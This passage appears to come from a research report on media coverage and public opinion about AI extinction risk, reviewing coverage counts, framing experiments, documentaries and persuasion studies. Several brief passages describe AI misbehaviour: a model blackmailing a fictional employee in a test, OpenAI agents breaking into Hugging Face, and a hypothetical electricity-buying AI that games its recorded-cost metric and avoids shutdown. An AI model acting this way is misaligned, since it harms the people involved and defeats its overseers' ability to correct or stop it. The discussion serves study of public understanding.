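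Even so, few of the articles were about machines more intelligent than people. About 1.9 percent mentioned artificial general intelligence both before and after the release, but the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100, so people who read the news in general would have seen the subject far more often.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best count of extinction coverage. It examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found that 16,312 mentioned harms or risks. Of those, 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks, a category that included extinction, loss of control and misalignment. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the AI articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles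 that mentioned harms or risks, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

The 3 percent figure is approximate, but the true share is unlikely to be a majority. Two people coded 1,060 of the harms and agreed almost perfectly (alpha = 0.97), but an AI model coded the rest and was much less accurate. Allaham and colleagues reported only the categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases the human coders found. They could also download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls.

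The coding scheme probably matters more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, placed 20 percent of American articles on AI's harms in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category includes extinction, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. A writer could quote the 20 percent to show that the press is obsessed with dangerous AI, or the 7 percent to show the opposite.

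Within the broader category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about systems that don't work well enough, and right-leaning ones about systems capable of mass harm. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risks slightly more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of articles on harms compared with 6.8 percent. Yet in Politico's poll of September 2026, American voters on the left were more likely than those on the right to see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Evidently, people's opinions don't just depend on how often their side's media mention the danger.

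### Why studies disagree about tone

Recent studies of the tone of AI coverage reach very different results. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classifies 18.3 percent as positive, 5.1 percent as negative and the rest as neutral. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47 percent of 498 articles were positive and 21 percent negative, but all the articles were about AI in companies. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) finds a cautious tone in three leading American dailies, which focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on the distant future.

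Studies disagree partly because some measure tone by the emotion of the words. A headline about AI helping doctors to fight a deadly cancer contains negative words, while a calm report of a scientist's estimate that AI will cause extinction may contain hardly any. German studies show how much the results can differ. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a sentiment analysis of 2,240 articles published in three German newspapers from 2016 to 2021, in which 86 percent were positive about AI. Other researchers coded the frames (the storylines used to present an issue) in illustrated articles from 2019 in six publications, including the same three newspapers. Of these articles, 27 percent fell into a group that stressed AI's opportunities and 22 percent into one that stressed its risks.

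Coverage also differs by country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that Chinese state-aligned media almost never present AI as a risk. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news emphasises caution more strongly than innovation, and warns against mistaking this for a global consensus. But another study, described in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found American articles on generative AI more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of specialised and local outlets. Readers of a national American newspaper and an American trade magazine may therefore get quite different impressions.

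### Who gets quoted

For thirty years, British and American journalists relied on a small group of experts. In a study by Brennen and colleagues, cited by Ryazanov and colleagues, ten AI scholars received 70 percent of the media space given to AI scholars in each country. Women made up 6 percent of the sample, and experts from industry had an advantage over those from universities. A few reporters also wrote much of the coverage. Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample.

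After ChatGPT's release, articles quoted people and mentioned leaders more often. References to leaders, such as chief executives and presidents, rose from 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the language that Ryazanov and colleagues classified. They did not count who was speaking, so this is only indirect evidence that industry gained influence. *Disappointment or hype?* gives better evidence that it matters who speaks, since it found that the three dailies were more positive about AI tools when only the developers or sellers discussed them.

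### Are the pictures mostly of robots?

Better Images of AI, a campaign group, invites people to search online for "AI images" and notice how many humanoid robots appear. It argues that such pictures suggest robots where there are none and hide the people responsible for the technology. Another critic compares illustrating an article on language models with a robot to illustrating an article on apples with a photograph of a pear.

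German newspapers and magazines illustrate articles about AI with people more often than with robots. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues coded 818 images from articles in six national publications. The articles all had AI in the headline or subtitle and appeared in 2019 or in the year starting in November 2022. People made up 44 percent of the objects pictured in the first period and 45 percent in the second. Robots fell from 16 to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent.

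These are shares of the objects shown, and one picture can contain several. The later period had 67 robots in 668 images, so at most about one image in ten showed a robot, compared with at most about one in four in 2019. Only 8 percent of the later articles on generative AI had a robot picture. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists stopped imagining AI as a robot once they could use ChatGPT, which is plausible but hard to test.

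The campaigners may still be right about search results and stock photographs, which differ from the pictures that editors at serious newspapers choose. The German study also left out tabloids. Most of the people pictured in the study were the subjects of the articles, such as scientists and managers, so their photographs don't show readers what AI looks like. When a robot appeared in the later period, it was humanoid 97 percent of the time.

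Studies of other outlets have mixed results. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite an automated analysis of articles on the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They also cite a study that found people in 72 percent of the New York Times's AI images and 85 percent of China Daily's. Reliance on robot images seems to vary by outlet, and in the German press it was already declining by 2023.

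### What one article does to its readers

In May 2024 researchers tested how news frames affected about 3,000 Americans. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. One group also read a made-up news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and another read a similar one on its risks. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, jobs, public safety and education. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer away from the control group's.

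| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Thinking that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Trust that science solves problems | no clear change | −0.22 |
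| Wanting scientists to understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article had two to three times the effect of the benefits article on the first three questions. The identical figures in the second and third rows may be a coincidence or a copying error in the published text. Either way, the effects are larger than those in Bingaman's experiment, which used film images and single sentences. This makes sense because a full article gives readers several reasons.

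The risks in the article were mostly familiar, such as surveillance, serious errors and students who no longer learn to write. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to the argument for AI takeover. It also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This exclusion didn't apply to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

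Two German experiments in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) gave weaker results. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk. Those who read the progress version trusted the chatbot more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

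That figure applies only to readers whose article described the chatbot in neutral terms. Other readers saw it described as precise and objective, like a machine, or as warm and empathetic, like a person. For these readers, the advantage of the progress version almost disappeared, falling to −0.05 points with the machine-like description (0.43 − 0.48) and 0.03 points with the human-like one (0.43 − 0.40). On average across the three groups, progress framing raised trust by only about 0.14 points. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the extra description reassured people who had read about risks but was redundant for those who had read about progress.

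In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again stressed either progress or risk, and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. Which version they read had no clear direct effect on their trust in the chatbot. Those who read the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. The two experiments used different articles and different chatbots, so they don't establish that using AI cancels the effect of reading about it.

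### From one article to months of coverage

Experiments can overstate the effect of news because they remove most of what normally weakens that effect. Participants have to read the article, see only one side and answer questions before they have time to forget what they read. At home, they might skip the article, discuss it with someone who disagrees or read a more optimistic one the next day.

A survey experiment that shows people one article can also understate the effect of news coverage. Regular readers may see dozens of such articles. As with films, the control group has usually seen many already, so one more may change little even if the coverage as a whole had a large effect. News can influence which subjects people consider important, and a single article hardly tests that.

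The long-term effect on support for AI could depend heavily on how fast each article's effect fades. Suppose somebody reads one benefits article and one risks article each week, and their effects simply add up. By the American figures, each pair lowers support by 0.43 points (0.67 − 0.24). If half of the accumulated effect remains from one week to the next, support settles 0.86 points lower (0.43 / 0.5). If only a tenth remains, it settles about 0.48 points lower. If nine tenths remained, support would fall by 4.3 points, more than most people could drop on a seven-point scale, so real effects must either fade faster than that or shrink with repetition. Neither the American researchers nor the German ones questioned people again later, so we can't tell from their results which of these cases is closest.

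Participants also never read both kinds of article, so even the assumption that the effects add up is a guess. A reader who has just seen the case for AI may be harder to frighten, or may remember the frightening article better.

### Does the press exaggerate the danger or repeat what companies say?

Many people in the technology industry think coverage exaggerates the danger. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and describes private complaints about an obsession with "killer robots". Nieman Lab, which carries the same essay, adds the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's charge that journalists promote claims about extinction at the expense of current problems. However, a University of Zurich study found that people who read such warnings stay alert to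 present harms. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says the public is getting a science-fiction version of AI and quotes the communication researcher Nick Diakopoulos on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Diakopoulos later helped produce the count in which only 7 percent of articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risks.

The Reuters Institute essay makes the opposite criticism, that coverage is often uncritical and helps companies build hype. Journalists' reliance on industry experts supports this, as does the more positive tone of articles that quote only developers. *Setting the AI Agenda* describes a Canadian study that found mainstream media avoided controversies about AI while the country was promoting itself as a leader in it. But newspapers elsewhere have been more sceptical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports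 less hype than expected in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023, though they tended to present AI's advance as inevitable.

The charge of exaggeration is weaker on the evidence up to 2024, at least for the average article. It may better fit the coverage people notice, since readers may prefer threatening news. These studies, like the counts of films, do not measure audience size. If the 3 percent of articles that raise extinction each had ten times as many readers as the others, they would account for about 24 percent of all reading about AI (30 / (30 + 97)).

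The two criticisms also overlap, because people inside AI companies are a major source of warnings about extinction. An article that quotes only a chief executive's prediction of catastrophe is both alarming and uncritical. A study that sorts coverage into "hype" and "fear" will classify that article as fear, even if the reporter checked the prediction no more carefully than the claims made at a product launch.

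The studies that counted extinction coverage predate the news of September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the probability of human extinction. Researchers had been giving such estimates in public for years. If so many people were surprised, earlier coverage had probably not emphasized them.

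News coverage of extinction could increase without explaining the risk any better. Ryazanov and colleagues found that vague threats became more common as AI news grew. Allaham and colleagues counted articles that discuss misalignment in the same "existential" category as articles that only mention the end of humanity. None of these studies counted how often journalists explain why an AI might pursue the wrong goals.

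## Do documentaries and public warnings about AI persuade people?

Campaigners who want the public to worry about AI can make their case directly, in documentaries, talks, videos and articles, without relying on journalists. These warnings change minds, at least briefly. In several studies, people who had just read, watched or heard that AI could wipe out humanity rated the danger higher than they had before, or higher than people who hadn't seen the warning. But the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the change lasts.

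The most ambitious recent documentary about AI, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Nobody seems to have published a survey of its viewers.

### What The AI Doc argues

Daniel Roher, who directed the film with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his son would live in. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026) reports that the film-makers interviewed more than 40 people on camera, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Elon Musk agreed to take part but did not appear.

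In *Movie Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says the film first presents the people who fear extinction. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, explains why an AI would seek power and survival, which is the third step of the researchers' argument for takeover risk. An AI can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and it could destroy people without hating them, as road builders destroy an ants' nest. The film mostly omits the second step, as *Transcendence* and the Hawking article did. Mowshowitz can't remember anyone using the word "alignment", and says the film doesn't otherwise discuss that problem. Viewers hear that an AI might want something other than what people want, but apparently not how training could cause this.

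Optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis appear next and reply that technology has improved people's lives throughout history. Critics including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru then raise present problems such as deepfakes and inequality. After that, the film covers the race between AI companies.

Roher ends up between the camps. According to Infobae's *Ser apocaloptimista, la nueva mentalidad tecnológica* (2026), an "apocaloptimist" accepts both the risks and the opportunities and believes people can still change course. This is more an attitude than a claim about the world, since viewers could adopt it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent.

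The film ends with a call to action by Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for people who have seen the film, offers a discussion guide and invites them to join a "Human Movement". The movement's seven principles include testing AI products before release, holding companies liable for harm and agreeing international limits. None mentions extinction or superintelligence, although fear of extinction prompted Roher to look for answers. When the film reached Netflix, the organisation asked people to share it with five others and host screenings, hoping to create "massive public pressure", according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026).

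### Is the film balanced?

Mowshowitz calls the film "a brilliant piece of work", partly because people on opposite sides recommended it. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, found it fairly balanced. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, which wants an international treaty to stop companies from building superintelligence, also recommended it. Roher tends to be swayed by whoever he is talking to, and Mowshowitz thinks this works because Roher doesn't hide it.

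The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found the film misleading and manipulative, arguing in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that it gives people who predict extinction far more authority than their evidence deserves and leaves out their most extreme positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Harris appears as a moderate between the two camps, but his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging on existential risk.

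False balance means treating two views as equal when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. The term doesn't fit the dispute about extinction very well, because prominent AI researchers disagree about it. Weiss-Blatt's complaint that Roher rarely challenges his interviewees is stronger, and several other reviewers shared it. It also applies to his interviews with the optimists. Mowshowitz thought they offered almost no argument beyond technology's past record, though he acknowledged economist Robin Hanson's point that better arguments may exist. Viewers who found the pessimists more convincing may therefore have heard only a weak version of the optimists' case.

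Weiss-Blatt also disputes three factual claims in the film:

- Ladish says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Both descriptions can be true, since writing a scenario that provokes blackmail is different from training a model to do it. But a viewer who hears only Ladish's version could easily think the behaviour was spontaneous.
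- Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for a 20-year pause, says there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists many laws that already apply to AI, including those on consumer protection and discrimination. Most of these govern what people do with AI products, however, and Leahy was talking about development.
- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt considers this highly misleading and points out that golf courses in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 32 times as much water as its data centres.

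Roher and Tyrell don't seem to have answered Weiss-Blatt directly. Screen Anarchy's critic partly defends *The AI Doc* (2026), arguing that its refusal to take sides sounds frustrating but reflects immense uncertainty. That uncertainty may justify Roher's conclusion, but it doesn't excuse mistakes about facts he could have checked. Replying to a reader, Weiss-Blatt agreed that the film gives the optimists room, but objected that it ends by recruiting activists. This objection, unlike the one about the blackmail claim, isn't about accuracy, since a film can be fair and still ask its viewers to do something.

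### How many people saw it?

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It took $1,271,825 over two weeks in 786 American cinemas (The Numbers, 2026). If tickets cost $12 on average, that is about 106,000 people, or one American in 3,200. *Transcendence* sold more than 25 times as many tickets.

The streaming audience is probably much larger, but its size is unclear. The film came to Peacock in May and to Netflix on 15 September. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) reports that the most popular English-language film on Netflix that week had 9.7 million views, so *The AI Doc* can't have had more. Even if it had nearly that many, each by a different American adult, fewer than 4 percent of American adults would have seen it on Netflix that week.

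Polls taken around the Netflix release can't show how the film affected public opinion. Politico's pollsters finished their interviews on the day of the release, so Netflix viewing had almost no effect on their 63 percent figure. Quinnipiac's poll came about two weeks later, but by then people had also heard about the summer's AI incidents and the warnings from inside AI companies. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) also mentions a United Nations warning about existential risk that month. On 12 October, Netflix also released *AI Gone Wild*, a documentary about how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Pozirekides, 2026, *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*).

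Asking people whether they had watched *The AI Doc* wouldn't solve the problem, since the news may have led frightened people to watch it, just as it may have led them to watch *The Terminator*. The news may also have affected Roher, who had made a film in favour of cautious optimism but said in October that he was "really scared", according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

### Short videos and articles

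Researchers have tested shorter warnings more directly. For a 2023 study, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after watching a video or reading an article about the risk. According to a forum post titled *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

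Participants also listed events that could cause human extinction. Depending on the video or article, between 26 and 64 percent moved AI up their list afterwards or added it for the first time. Each of the ten surveys had only 50 participants, so some of this variation is chance. If the true figure had been 40 percent in all ten, the highest and lowest results would typically have been about 21 points apart. The actual gap was 38 points, which suggests that some videos or articles worked better than others.

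A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning seems to have been especially persuasive. One reader of the summary credited Hawking's reputation, but another pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, whose book on AI risk came out in 2013. One video with 50 viewers is too little evidence to tell whether Hawking's reputation or Barrat's interview made the difference.

Georgiadis's study had no control group, so some participants may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers wanted, or because answering the same question twice made them think harder. The percentages for the lists also count only people who moved AI up. If a fifth of people had moved AI up at random and another fifth had moved it down, the study would still have reported greater awareness in 20 percent. The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem,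 since falls would have cancelled out rises.

### Fear or hope?

An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford did have a control group. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, three of which read an article about how powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. One article covered only the dangers, another was more hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

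The frightening article raised people's ratings of extinction risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of those who read the frightening article gave the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to dismiss the risk completely by giving the lowest rating.

All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Readers found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one, and it made them more confident that regulation would work. But people who felt more afraid also tended to support regulation more. These findings are compatible because people may want a law when they are worried and also think it would help.

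The frightening article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems, whereas feeling hopeful made people less likely to support one. This makes sense, because people who think others are already dealing with a problem have less reason to demand a halt. The best tone seems to depend on what a campaigner is asking for. However, the student used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

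### A book event at Harvard

The most dramatic figure comes from a talk that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys the audience filled in before and after the event.

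Eighty-nine people completed both. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies could continue largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

This 20-point rise makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median could only jump from one midpoint to the next, so it rose by 20 points once enough people had moved above 60 percent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most.

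| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent, though that question didn't include the assumption that development would continue unimpeded.

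Another 40 people answered the survey before the event but not after it. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise for everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The study also had no control group that heard a different speaker, such as a sceptic. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk.

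People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. But a good speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not the argument is sound, and no one was asked in the survey to explain the argument. The experts' reaction would be more informative, since they could compare the talk with what they already knew, but only two of the ten changed their estimates.

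### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm when they persuade people, because they draw attention away from problems AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example of this objection, a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical future systems than discrimination by the ones they already sell.

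The University of Zurich study *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) was designed to test this objection, and found that people stay alert to present harms. It consisted of three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

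Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing such disasters, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, it made AI seem slightly more capable of causing those harms. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

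One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. A much smaller fall is still possible, but the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals.

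The experiments provide less evidence about attention, which the critics say is scarce. Someone can rate both extinction and bias 8 out of 10, but can't spend the same hour campaigning against both. A stricter test would make people choose, for instance by dividing an imaginary budget between the two problems. The experiments also used a single set of headlines, and a year of alarming news might have a different effect.

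The results also don't cover newspapers, governments or funders, which have limited space, staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the findings count against the simplest version of the objection but leave the question open for institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

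In the press, at least, article counts up to late 2024 show little sign that extinction is crowding out other subjects. Similar counts of research grants, regulators' staff and new laws would test the objection much better than further surveys.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs and children instead?

Warnings about extinction may also fail to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to an unprecedented disaster. They recommend that campaigners lead with harms that people can easily imagine happening to themselves or their families. After years of prominent warnings, few people were searching online for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, during heavy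 news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots.

In one study, 1,063 Americans compared messages about AI on six themes, with three messages per theme. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

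Jain's 2026 poll of voters also supports their case. Nearly all the people who thought AI was likely to cause extinction left it off their list of top issues, so convincing more people of the danger might not produce many more votes.

But the test doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail, because one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them persuade people. The experiments with headlines and articles compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, and warnings about catastrophe did have an effect in those. The ranking also depends on the wording of a few sentences. A single message about an AI therapist greatly lowered the mental health score, and a badly written message could do the same to any theme.

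People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about jobs, the most popular theme, could therefore worry many people but lead few to call politicians.

Even a successful campaign might produce laws that are worth having but do little about a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. For example, parents who are angry about chatbots might win age limits and better protection for children. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to create demand for broader rules too, but they couldn't check this with their test. Such demand is more plausible for some policies than others. A requirement for outside safety testing could cover both chatbots' effects on children and a model's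 ability to escape its developers' control, whereas retraining people who lose their jobs would do nothing about loss of control. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about jobs also risk losing the public's trust if people find out.

Campaigners may be able to make messages about losing control of AI more concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those based on statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in October 2025, there were few real events they could use to describe losing control. The following July, OpenAI's agents took about 17,000 actions on Hugging Face's systems in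 two days, according to Pozirekides. A new test could compare that story with the messages about jobs and children.

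## Does having heard of AI risk mean understanding it?

A warning can convince people that AI is dangerous without teaching them why. By 2026 nearly all Americans had heard of AI, and most told pollsters they worried that it might threaten humanity, but many got basic questions about it wrong. Surveys have hardly ever tested whether people understand the argument for takeover risk, so that is harder to tell. Indirect evidence suggests that some people's fear depends on an idea common in films, that a machine becomes dangerous by becoming conscious.

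### From recognising a word to applying an argument

People can know about AI risk in several ways, from the least demanding to the most.

| What a person can do | Example | How a survey could check |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a word | Has heard of "superintelligence" | Ask whether they have heard of it |
| Retell a story | Describes Skynet's attack | Ask what comes to mind |
| State a claim | "AI could wipe us out" | Ask how likely that is |
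| Explain how the harm would arise | "Training could give it a goal that nobody intended" | Ask for a reason in their own words |
| Apply the explanation to a new case | Judges an AI unlike any in the films, and gives reasons | Describe such an AI and ask |

The order is only rough, since someone could explain the danger well without having heard the word "singularity". But being good at the easier tasks doesn't make people good at the harder ones. A fan who has seen every *Terminator* film can retell the story in detail without knowing how an AI might acquire the wrong goal.

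*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 percent of 5,119 American adults had heard at least a little about AI in February 2026, and 48 percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. Asked what technology first came to mind for AI, about three in ten named chatbots, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. In a March 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, 29 percent mentioned robots. The two surveys asked different questions, but chatbots seem to have replaced robots as the usual picture of AI. This picture is closer to the systems that researchers worry about, though a chatbot may look harmless because all it seems to do is talk.

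Knowing AI terms is a poor test of whether someone understands AI or its risks. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34 percent of Americans, and 41 percent of those who used AI daily, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", the technology behind chatbots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz replied that nobody needs to know what the letters stand for to use an LLM, which is true. Similarly, people can understand the risk of AI without knowing the word "singularity".

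### Two people with the same poll answer

Suppose two people tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI threatening human survival. One knows the subject from *The Terminator* and thinks machines turn on people once they become self-aware. The other has read the four-step argument, in which a capable AI acquires a goal its makers didn't intend, has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and succeeds. Quinnipiac's question about whether human misuse or autonomous AI is the bigger worry wouldn't distinguish between them, because both would choose autonomous AI.

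A new case would test whether someone understands AI risk. Suppose a city uses an AI to buy its electricity. The AI has no feelings or body. It reads prices, writes messages and makes payments, and its developers trained it to keep the recorded cost low. Could this system be dangerous?

The film viewer will probably say no. It can't hate anyone or fear death, it has no hands, and somebody can unplug it.

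The reader of the argument would look at the goal first. The recorded cost is only a stand-in for what the city wants, so the AI might learn to shift costs to places where the records don't show them. If the operators noticed and decided to switch it off, it would have a reason to avoid that, because it couldn't keep the recorded cost low once it was off. It could act without hands by writing to people and paying them. The reader would then ask how capable it is. A simple buying program might cause an expensive mess, while a far more capable system with access to many power grids could do much worse. Calling every AI dangerous, including spam filters, would misapply the argument as badly as calling the electricity buyer safe because it has no feelings.

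The two would also want different remedies. The viewer might support a ban on conscious machines or robot soldiers, and would relax if scientists announced that no existing AI is conscious. The reader would want tests of what a system has learned in training, limits on the accounts and computers it can access, and perhaps a halt to developing more capable systems until those tests are good enough. A ban on conscious machines would do nothing about the electricity buyer. The viewer and the reader could agree on keeping software away from nuclear weapons.

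This viewer is a simplification, and a more thoughtful one might remember that Skynet is itself a computer network. But films mostly leave out how a machine gets the wrong goal, so viewers have to work that out for themselves. A pollster could check whether they have with one question, asking whether an AI proven not to be conscious would therefore be safe.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which surveyed Americans in 2023, found more concern about sentient AI than about AI in general. That fits the film viewer's reasoning, although some respondents may have assumed that a sentient machine would also be more capable.

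### What happens when people hear that AI isn't conscious

Better evidence comes from FrameWorks, an American institute that studies how to explain social issues to the public. It wanted a definition of AI that would help people talk about bias and regulation. One version described AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) reports that some participants in focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The statement that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to describe AI as a technology that people can control.

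These people reacted as the film viewer would. They apparently feared AI because they believed it was conscious, since their fear faded when they stopped believing this. The evidence is limited because the focus groups had 36 participants in total and the brief does not give the number who changed their minds.

A pilot survey of 250 people, described in a FrameWorks Institute methods supplement, points in the same direction. Participants first defined AI in their own words, and one of the four main themes in their answers was a sentient, autonomous entity. Each person then read one of five definitions. Afterwards, 21 percent said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions reduced the focus on sentience. Everyone answered the same nine questions before and after reading, and there was no comparison group that skipped the reading, so some of the measured improvement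 may come from answering the questions twice.

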